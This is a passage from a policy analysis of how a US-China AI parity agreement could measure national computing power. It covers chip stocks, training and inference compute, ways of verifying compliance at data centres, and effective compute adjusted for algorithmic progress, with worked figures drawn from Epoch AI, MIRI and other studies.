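Chips outside the declared sites are harder to find. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are traceable, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Their estimate relies on public sources, and intelligence agencies may know more.

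Larger sites are harder to hide. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about ten megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. Satellites can usually spot such a site if nobody tries to disguise it. One automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten describe found every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container. If a state concealed its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

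Hidden chips would distort the estimate of a small stock much more than that of a large one. Half a million undeclared H100-equivalents would add about 27 per cent to China's estimated stock at the end of 2025, but only 3 per cent to the American one. A state would need at least fifty secret data centres to hide that many chips with no more than 10,000 at each site, and every site would need its own power supply and staff who could reveal it.

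## Training runs and deployed models as measures of computing

A count of chips shows how much computing a state has, but not how the state uses it. The same chips could train one very large model, run thousands of small experiments or run a model for millions of users. Negotiators could instead count only the computing used to train models, or only the computing available to run them.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

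DeepSeek published enough about V3, the model from which it made R1, for outsiders to estimate its training compute in two ways.

The first method starts from the chips and multiplies their number by peak speed, utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved) and time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies apply it to each customer's records. DeepSeek said that the main stage of V3's training took about 2.7 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, each with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At full speed those hours would come to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. No developer reaches full speed, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for this kind of training. That puts V3 between 1.4 and 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

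The second estimate starts from the model and its data. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every weight (or parameter) that the model uses takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a single pass costs two operations per parameter. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses this figure for running a finished model. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how each weight should change, which costs about twice as much again:

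training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The two estimates agree if DeepSeek's chips ran at about 34 per cent of that peak speed.

A rival would struggle to estimate training compute from outside by either method. It might see the data centre but would have to guess how heavily its chips were used, and few leading American companies publish the size of their models or datasets. An inspector with access to both sets of figures could check one against the other. If a developer declared a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP but its chips had been busy long enough for three times that, the developer would have to explain the difference.

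### The largest run or a year of research

A parity rule could limit either the largest training run in each state or all the computing each state uses for AI research in a year. The largest run is the simpler choice, and it bears most directly on how good a state's best model can be. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 150 times the computing used to train V3. Companies disclose so little that newer runs may be larger.

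However, the final run uses only a small part of a company's computing for research and development. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on the final training of their released models with their total spending on such computing. The share was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The final runs' shares of computing operations are probably somewhat higher than their shares of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

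The two rules can therefore disagree about who is ahead. Imagine that State A has ten million H100-equivalents and State B has one million, and that both use half of them for research. State A has five equal companies, each of which puts a tenth of its research computing into its largest run. State B has a single national project, which puts two-fifths of its research computing into one run. With every chip at 35 per cent of 10^15 FLOP/s, a year's work looks like this:

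| What the rule counts | State A | State B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research computing | 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP | 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP | A, by 10 to 1 |
| Largest single run | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP | B, by 2 to 1 |

Something like this could happen with the real stocks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. China's whole stock at that time was about 1.9 million, using the central estimate of smuggling. If Beijing could have used all of these chips to train one model at 35 per cent utilisation, it would have matched the computing used in the Grok 4 run in about nine days.

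Beijing could not in practice have done this, because the chips belong to many owners, sit at many sites and include both Nvidia and Huawei models that do not work together easily. But a run of that size would have needed only a fraction of them for a few months. Washington could also concentrate its chips, and it has far more to concentrate because, as Epoch AI points out, the top laboratories do not use much of the world's AI computing. The size of a state's largest run therefore depends partly on how the state organises its industry.

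Each rule would also change how the two states behave. Under a cap on the largest run, the state with more chips could use the surplus for experiments, find better training methods and apply them in a run at the limit, as navies built cruisers to exactly 10,000 tons. A cap on all research would push both states to cut experiments and put more into a few big runs. Counting all research might also overstate the leader's advantage, because a follower can skip experiments whose results it already knows. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in their figures. MiniMax, which spent a larger share on final runs, fits it, but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

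The United States would probably prefer a limit on the size of the largest training run, because most of its tenfold lead in computing would not count toward that limit. But it would give up the chance to use that lead to train a much larger model than China can.

### What belongs to a training run

Both rules need a definition of training, and developers' methods have made training harder to define. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Making the attempts is inference, even though the purpose is training.

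If a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as V3 does, writes ten trillion tokens of attempts and learns from the best one trillion, the writing takes 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP and the learning 2.2 × 10^23. A rule that counted only the learning would miss more than three-quarters of the work. Estimates from chip time also become less reliable, because chips run much less efficiently during reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip speed during this stage range from 1 to 20 per cent of peak.

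Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from, raises the same problem, but the computing may have taken place months earlier, in another company or country. If the rule leaves this computing out, developers can move work from the training run into data preparation. If the rule includes it, the computing used to write any answer a model has ever given might count towards a later run that uses that answer, and distillation would be very hard to police.

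The distinction between research and inference could also disappear. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* made the very aggressive prediction that, by the end of 2027, a leading company would be able to run about a million copies of superintelligent AI on 6 per cent of its computing, mostly with chips specialised for inference. Even much weaker AI researchers would do research by running finished models, so a limit on research computing would have to cover some inference too.

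A developer can also split one run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres. A customer could also rent chips from several cloud companies and stay below the limit at each. *Near-Term Verification Methods* says the cloud companies would probably have to share their records to detect this.

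### Equal limits in a proposed treaty

The most detailed proposal for limits on training has a different purpose from parity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans until it is safe to do so. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards such AI as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and the same limits would apply to both:

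| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they limit operations, which are fairly easy to define and count. They set the ban at 10^24 operations, slightly less than developers had used for models near the leading edge in August 2025, such as V3. They chose that level because they expected models to become dangerous only at some higher level with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. They also propose restrictions on research, since the same number of operations produces better models each year.

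The lower limit of 10^23 FLOP covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP each, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using these models, but it could stop large improvements to them.

The threshold of 10^22 FLOP depends on how many chips the treaty would leave unmonitored. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement can state a limit in FLOP or in FLOP/s, and the draft treaty does both. It would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s working with 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent of peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to cross that limit by accident. A cheat using the same chips would need two years to reach the higher limit of 10^24 FLOP.

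The draft also closes several of the gaps in the definition of a run. It treats fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated self-play as training. It counts operations in the developer's number format or as 16-bit equivalents, whichever total is higher, so a developer could not lower its count by switching to shorter numbers.

The plan sets the same limits for both states but would not make them equal. It bans training runs that use at least one five-hundredth of the computing used to train Grok 4, so neither state could train a new leading model. Each could keep running its existing models on all its chips, with inspectors present. The United States would give up its advantage in training, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of its technological lead among the plan's drawbacks. But it could still run many more copies of existing models than the other state.

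### When more copies beat a better model

Repeated attempts improve the chance of solving some problems. If a better model solves a problem 40 per cent of the time and a weaker one 10 per cent of the time, ten independent attempts by the weaker model have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). A state with the weaker model but ten times the inference capacity could therefore solve more of these problems.

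Running many copies of a weaker model can make up for its weakness only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded and the attempts do not all fail for the same reason. This approach suits a search for software flaws, because the attacker can test each result, but not advice on strategy, which nobody can check quickly. If the model can never solve the problem, running more copies will not help. The number of copies therefore matters most once a model is good enough for a job, which may already be true for many ordinary jobs.

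### From chips to tokens to copies

The number of copies a state can run depends heavily on the model and the task. Epoch AI estimated this number for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, running on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. It calculated each rack's output from the chips' rated speeds, then adjusted the result to fit 111 real tests of a closely related model. With requests of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, one rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second. If each copy must generate at least 35 tokens a second, one rack can run about 11,400 copies.

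Longer requests reduce this sharply. For the world's stock of these racks and a newer version, Epoch AI put total output at 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. If a state's output fell in the same proportions, 1,000 GB200 racks would support:

| Length of each request | Tokens written per second | Copies at 35 tokens a second |
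|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 400 million | 11 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 120 million | 3.4 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 10 million | 290,000 |

The longest requests resemble the work of AI agents, which carry out long tasks and must keep a lot of text in context. The same 72,000 chips could therefore run 11 million assistants or fewer than 300,000 agents.

Memory bandwidth explains much of the difference. To write the next token for a group of users, the chips read all the weights from memory once, along with cached data for each user's text. Kimi's trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. A text of about 8,000 tokens adds roughly 0.28 gigabytes per user, so 1,000 users add 280. The rack can read 576,000 gigabytes a second, so it needs at least 1.35 milliseconds to read all 780 gigabytes and produce one token for every user. The table applies this calculation to other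 cases.

| Case, with 1,000 users | Data read per round | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits each | 780 GB | 740,000 |
| The same model at 8 bits | 1,280 GB | 450,000 |
| 250 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 405 GB | 1.4 million |
| 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits, half the bandwidth | 780 GB | 370,000 |

These are upper limits, since they leave out the arithmetic and the time needed to process the request. In the tests, the racks achieved only about 30 per cent of their rated bandwidth. But the table shows how much a developer can gain by compressing a model into fewer bits, at some risk to its quality, or by using a smaller one. Speculative decoding, a software technique in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together, also raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times on the same chips.

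Memory capacity can also be the limit. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that a chip can run short of room for users' text while its processors and memory connections are both partly idle. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once with leading models, or billions with efficient open ones.

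H100-equivalents capture little of newer chips' advantage in running agents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The United States has been buying most of the newest chips, so its lead in inference capacity is probably larger than its lead in H100-equivalents.

Converting copies into workers adds more uncertainty. When Epoch AI replaced its own method with the assumption that a human brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, its estimate of how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy fell about 500-fold, to around 100,000. A treaty could avoid a dispute over this conversion by rating each type of chip by its output in tokens per second, using one reference model and one request length, though the two governments would then argue over the test.

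### How companies divide their chips

OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40.

Neither company has to keep to these shares. A developer can switch many of its chips within days from serving customers to training a model, if the chips have fast enough connections. It loses revenue but no equipment. A low figure for training compute may therefore be a poor guide to what a state could do next month, just as a low count of deployed warheads was a poor guide to how many the United States had in storage.

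### Telling training from inference

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would have to know what the chips in a data centre were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into checking that declared work is what the operator claims, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. Inspectors can approach the first two checks by adding up the available chip time, subtracting the time used by work they have confirmed, and asking whether enough remains for a banned run.

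The share of chip time that inspectors must account for depends on the limit set on training runs. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has nine million chip-days in a 90-day period. At 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 1.2 million chip-days, so inspectors would have to account for 87 per cent of the chip time to rule it out. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 11,700, so they would have to account for 99.87 per cent. A strict limit is therefore much harder to verify than a loose one, at least where large data centres keep operating.

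The main methods differ widely in how soon states could use them:

| Method | What inspectors would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Compare logs and bills with the chips present | Near term |
| Re-running work | Repeat samples of the declared work | Needs a computing cluster that both states trust |
| Network limits | Slow the connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing equipment |
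| Network recording | Compare all traffic with the declared work | Outline design |
| Power readings | Look for the pattern of training in electricity use | Research |
| Features inside chips | Have each chip keep a log of its work | Unsolved security problems |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Question staff and protect those who report cheating | Now |

Records take the least effort to gather, but they are also the easiest evidence to forge. They work best when a government checks a company that fears prosecution. Under a treaty, the government and the company might falsify them together.

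Re-running part of the training is harder to fool. While training a model, a developer saves copies of the weights at intervals. An inspector picks one interval at random, starts from the first copy, repeats the training with the declared data and code, and checks that the result matches the next copy. This requires a cluster that both states trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order" because each state must be sure that the other cannot use it to steal a model. The match may also be inexact, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. A match proves that the declared work took place, but it does not show what the other chips were doing.

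Network limits are meant to make training impractical rather than to detect it. The chips in a large training run must constantly exchange updates to the weights, whereas chips running inference need to send little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. For a trillion-parameter model, one full set of updates at two bytes per weight is two terabytes, which would take about four and a half hours to send over a link of one gigabit per second. Ten thousand exchanges would take about five years. The same link could easily carry the text for hundreds of thousands of tokens a second.

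Network limits are becoming less effective as developers learn to train with fewer and smaller data exchanges between groups of chips. They also don't restrict training within a group. At the same precision and utilisation as before, a group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months without any outside connection. Network limits would therefore suit a cap near today's largest runs much better than the lower limit Scher and colleagues propose.

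*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic rather than slowing it. A device at the edge of the data centre would convert everything that passes through it into short timestamped codes that reveal nothing by themselves. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that its declared work produces the same codes. The design is only schematic so far, and it does not address whether the declared work is allowed.

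Power readings reveal less about a model, which makes them easier for a state to accept. Chips in a training run work in step, so their electricity use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models training as a signal that repeats about once a second, and ordinary inference as lacking that repetition. However, the site's electrical equipment can remove the signal if it suppresses fluctuations near that frequency, and a state that wanted to cheat might install such equipment on purpose.

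Sensors closer to the chip should lose less of the signal. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current feeding an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and other work, including training hidden within declared inference. Inspectors would have to install such sensors inside the servers, which is much more intrusive than reading a meter outside.

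Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from power use, network traffic and chip activity, across ten kinds of model. Nobody in those tests tried to disguise their work, and researchers have not systematically tested the software against operators who do. Even if every operator were honest, mistaking 5 per cent of 1,000 permitted jobs for training would give inspectors 50 false alarms to investigate. Power readings alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

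Logs kept by the chips would give the clearest view. But Chinese inspectors would have to trust chips designed by American companies, American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's, and states might have to replace chips that were not secure enough. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a separate monitoring processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify compliance, but that a determined state could probably evade the technical ones until much more research is done. Until then, verification would have to rely mainly on physical access. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for inspectors who stay on site and requires operators to switch off any AI chips whose use nobody can verify. That would be costly for companies and very hard for states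 to accept at military data centres, where the draft allows less intrusive checks.

Negotiators could avoid much of this with a type rule that counted every chip in a large, well-connected cluster as a training chip, whatever it was doing, as SALT II counted every launcher of a MIRV type as a MIRV launcher. Operators who accepted permanent network limits could have their chips counted as inference only, as the Soviet Union could exempt its tankers from the bomber count by making them visibly unable to drop bombs. The total would overstate how much training each state did, but inspectors could check it by looking at cables and switches.

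## Effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms

A training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a better model today than it did a few years ago, because developers have found better methods and better data. A treaty that counted only operations would miss this improvement. Effective compute includes it by multiplying the operations in a run by a factor for how efficiently the developer uses them, relative to a base year:

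effective compute = training compute × efficiency factor

efficiency factor = compute needed in the base year ÷ compute needed now, for the same result

Suppose a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024 would take 2 × 10^24 in 2026. The factor for 2026 is then five, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP that year counts as 5 × 10^24 FLOP of 2024 compute. The naval yardstick of 1929 similarly adjusted a cruiser's tonnage for its age and guns.

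*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, while effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. A treaty that counted only operations would understate growth in effective compute by a factor of 2.5 each year, or about 15 over three years.

### How researchers estimate the factor

Nobody can measure the factor directly, so researchers infer it from existing models. The simplest way is to pick a score and find the least compute needed to reach it in each later year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early attempt from 2020, in which Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 image-recognition models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

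The result depended on the target score. Early models can reach an easy target just by using more compute, so better methods seem to contribute little. But early models might need an impossible amount of compute to reach a hard target, in which case better methods seem to account for almost all the improvement.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation in which the same model size and the same amount of data count for more each year. They estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a gain of about 3 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only the first stage of training, not the later stage in which developers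 teach a model to follow instructions or to reason.

A second study by the same lead author found faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much the score rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The two can be separated by estimating k within families of models that differ in size but share a training recipe. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

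This figure depends heavily on which model family is used. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives an estimate of about 4x per year and the LLaMA 3.1 family about 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. The three families contain only twelve models in total.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got a higher figure by measuring how fast followers catch up. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of a series of scores. The median fall in that compute was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold. As a check, the paper's full version compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer model appeared seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the compute and did better on tests, which implies that the compute needed fell about 40-fold a year.

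The weights behind the figure of 60 were subjective, and the rates for individual scores ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. One commenter objected that xAI's Grok 3 had used compute unusually wastefully, which would make later models look efficient. Removing Grok 3 and one other large model cut the weighted average from 57 to 44 but left the median at 16. Newer models may also do better partly because their developers trained them with the tests in mind, or because they reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. After considering other work, MIRI estimated a rate of about 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

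More recent work has not narrowed the range. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, the lead author of the two earlier studies, gave a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He admitted that his 2024 study had wrongly treated every laboratory's methods as equally good at any given date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses 2 to 6 times a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at about 1.6 times a year when data and model size are fixed. In October, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still found that estimates differed by an order of magnitude.

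### Who is ahead when the factor changes

If State A has ten times as much training compute as State B, but State B's methods are a year ahead, State A's lead in effective compute is 10 divided by the yearly factor of algorithmic improvement. If State A's methods are a year ahead instead, its lead is 10 multiplied by that factor.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | If B's methods are a year ahead | If A's methods are a year ahead |
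|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | A leads, 6.3 to 1 | A leads, 16 to 1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | A leads, 3.3 to 1 | A leads, 30 to 1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | A leads, 1.7 to 1 | A leads, 60 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | Equal | A leads, 100 to 1 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | B leads, 1.6 to 1 | A leads, 160 to 1 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | B leads, 6 to 1 | A leads, 600 to 1 |

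With State B ahead in methods, published estimates can therefore support a lead for either state or exact parity. The range of 1 to 50 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* alone covers outcomes from a tenfold lead for State A to a fivefold lead for State B.

State A could fairly object to the MIRI figures. They measure how little compute followers need to match an existing result, partly by copying the leader's methods or training on its model's outputs. If State B leads in methods, it has nobody to copy. The catch-up rate would be a better guide to how soon State A could match State B's latest model.

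The two sides would also have to decide whether savings from distillation count. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out distilled models because compute spent on another model had helped to produce them. MIRI kept them in because followers will normally use whatever models exist. Suppose State B reaches a given score with a fifth of the usual compute by training on the outputs of State A's model. State B has saved compute, but State A would say that its own compute had made up the difference. The saving also ends once State B reaches the level of the model it is copying.

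There is little evidence that China's methods are a year ahead. The closest is R1, which came close to matching OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and speculatively puts o1 at ten times that. But it notes that Google and OpenAI developed many of the most important methods, including the first reasoning models, and that testing new methods takes a lot of compute. It concludes that distillation could shrink a tenfold gap severalfold but probably could not close it.

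If American methods are ahead, a cap on effective compute would be very unattractive to Washington. If algorithmic efficiency grows 6 times a year and the United States is a year ahead, equal caps would let it perform only a sixth as many operations as China.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

A single factor makes sense only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with the LSTM, a standard design before 2017, and the transformer, which nearly all current chatbots use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to predict text moderately well, and 29 times as much to predict it better.

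Suppose State A had ten times State B's compute but still used LSTMs, while State B used transformers. State A would have 27 per cent more effective compute by the easier standard, but State B would be ahead by almost 3 to 1 by the harder one, with no change in either state's chips or methods.

The base year causes a similar problem. If a treaty used LSTMs as the baseline for measuring transformers, the factor would rise every year that developers trained larger models, even if nobody invented anything. If the baseline were an early transformer, training larger models would barely change the factor, because Gundlach and colleagues found that later refinements to the transformer saved about the same proportion of compute at every size they tried. Two governments that chose different baselines could therefore report very different rates of progress, even if they agreed on all the experiments.

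They estimate by extrapolation that most of the progress they could account for between 2017 and 2023 came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more at larger scale. If that is right, the state with more compute gets more out of the same method. A year's lead in methods would then be worth less to State B, whose training runs are smaller, than the table suggests.

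The evidence for this is still limited. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions concern runs 100,000 times larger. The experiments also provide little evidence about better data, which Ho suspects is behind most of the measured gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training efficiency rose 10-fold each year, V3's training would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho finds this hard to explain by design alone, since the two models' designs do not look that different.

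### Why each state would dispute the other's factor

Satellites can photograph data centres, but analysts have to infer how efficient a country's algorithms are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares algorithmic progress to productivity, which economists estimate as the growth left over after they have counted extra workers and machines. Algorithmic progress is likewise the improvement that extra training compute does not explain, so an error in the compute estimate also distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress. If American analysts thought a Chinese training run had used half its actual compute, they would overestimate the efficiency of China's methods by a factor of two.

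Outsiders often have no compute figure for a model. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined the public record for a selection of models and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model from 2026. Many leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, so a calculation from public data would probably describe China's methods better than America's.

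Developers can measure their own efficiency much more precisely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains how its developers did so:

1. Train a baseline model at several increasing sizes and plot how its results improve with compute.
2. Add one new method and train the model again at each size.
3. Use the plot to find how much compute the baseline would have needed to do as well, and divide that by the compute actually used.

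If the baseline would have needed 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP to match the new method's 10^21 FLOP run, the new method's efficiency is 1.3. An inspector would need the method, the data and enough chips to repeat the test.

If a state revealed a training method to its rival during an inspection, the rival could use it in its next run, and the inspection would remove part of the difference it was meant to measure. Telling a rival where missile silos are, by contrast, doesn't reduce a state's advantage in silos.

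Under a cap, each state would also have reason to mislead, because it would want a low factor for itself, as with the naval yardstick. A developer could show inspectors last year's recipe and hide the current one. A rival might suspect this if the model seemed too good for the declared compute, but the developer could say the difference came from good data or luck.

Even if both states were fully honest, neither would have a single figure for its algorithmic efficiency. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Over that period, methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning and 11-fold on a mathematics test. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient.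 Within the same company, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom, and 186 times as efficient on mathematics. A negotiator could therefore justify a wide range of factors by choosing which company, model and test to use.

A method's efficiency may also depend on who uses it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that some innovations suit only one firm's combination of models, chips and supporting software. A method tuned for Nvidia's chips might save much less compute on Huawei's, so the two states could measure the same method correctly and get different results.

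Mertens and colleagues also give a good reason to leave the factor out. Among the most capable models, differences in training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of differences in performance. Better methods mattered more for making small models cheaply. On that evidence, a plain count of operations would be a fair guide to which state could build the best model. But their data end in March 2025, and according to Epoch AI, models improved over the following year without much growth in training compute.

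### One factor, a joint panel or a private estimate

The two states could avoid arguing about each other's methods by applying one agreed factor to both states' compute, but this would not change the measure of parity. If both multiply their compute by 6, a lead of 10 to 1 becomes 60 to 6, which is the same ratio.

A shared factor would matter for a cap meant to keep models below a certain level of capability. Such a cap has to fall as methods improve. To hold the draft treaty's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP at the same level of capability for two years, the parties would have to lower it as follows:

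| Yearly factor | Cap after two years |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP |

The last figure is too low to require any approval under the draft, and 16 H100s could perform that many operations in about three days. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if methods keep improving, developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) checked how many past innovations had needed more compute than various caps would allow, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

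A joint panel could revise the factor every year by scoring public models on an agreed set of tests, which would not require either state to reveal its methods. The European Union's AI Act is a partial precedent. It allows updates to its compute threshold but, as Ansari notes, contains no formula for them. One proposal Ansari cites would raise that threshold to 10^26 FLOP, whereas a treaty meant to stop dangerous models would need to lower its limit over time. The panel would therefore need clear instructions about the limit's purpose.

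The panel would also have to work with the same uncertain evidence as everyone else. If new data raised its estimate from 3 times a year to 16, the permitted compute for the next year would be less than a fifth of what both states had planned for. The treaty could limit how far the factor may move in any year, though the compute cap might then fall behind the technology. The panel also could not simply combine the separate savings from each known method. In one experiment by Gundlach and colleagues, a set of improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate effects.

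Existing proposals avoid the problem by using physical units. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which four set numerical thresholds, all in FLOP or FLOP/s. The bans on training start at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

Under a treaty of that kind, each government could still use effective compute for its own assessments. It knows its own methods, has some intelligence about its rival's, and would not have to persuade anyone else of the result. The US government, for example, could estimate how far ahead Chinese methods would have to be to offset a tenfold American lead in computing operations, and watch for signs of such an advantage.

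A government would have good reason to make such estimates even if the treaty didn't mention them. Tadepalli simulated whether AI systems could speed up AI research on a fixed stock of chips until progress kept accelerating by itself. This happened in none of the simulations where efficiency gains were in the slowest fifth, and in 85 per cent of those where they were in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli uses "effective compute" to mean the amount of research that running models can supply, not the compute used to train them. A cap on chips might therefore keep two states level if efficiency improves slowly, but not if it improves quickly.

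Private estimates could still lead both governments to conclude that they were behind under the same treaty. Neither could show the other its reasoning without revealing its own methods or what its spies had learned.

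## Benchmark tests of model capability

Negotiators could test each state's finished models without examining its algorithms. A benchmark score reflects everything that went into a model, including the methods its developer keeps secret. But competent testers can reach very different conclusions about the same model.

### Four verdicts on the gap

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 and let anyone download its weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, ran the model on rented servers and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, and therefore about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

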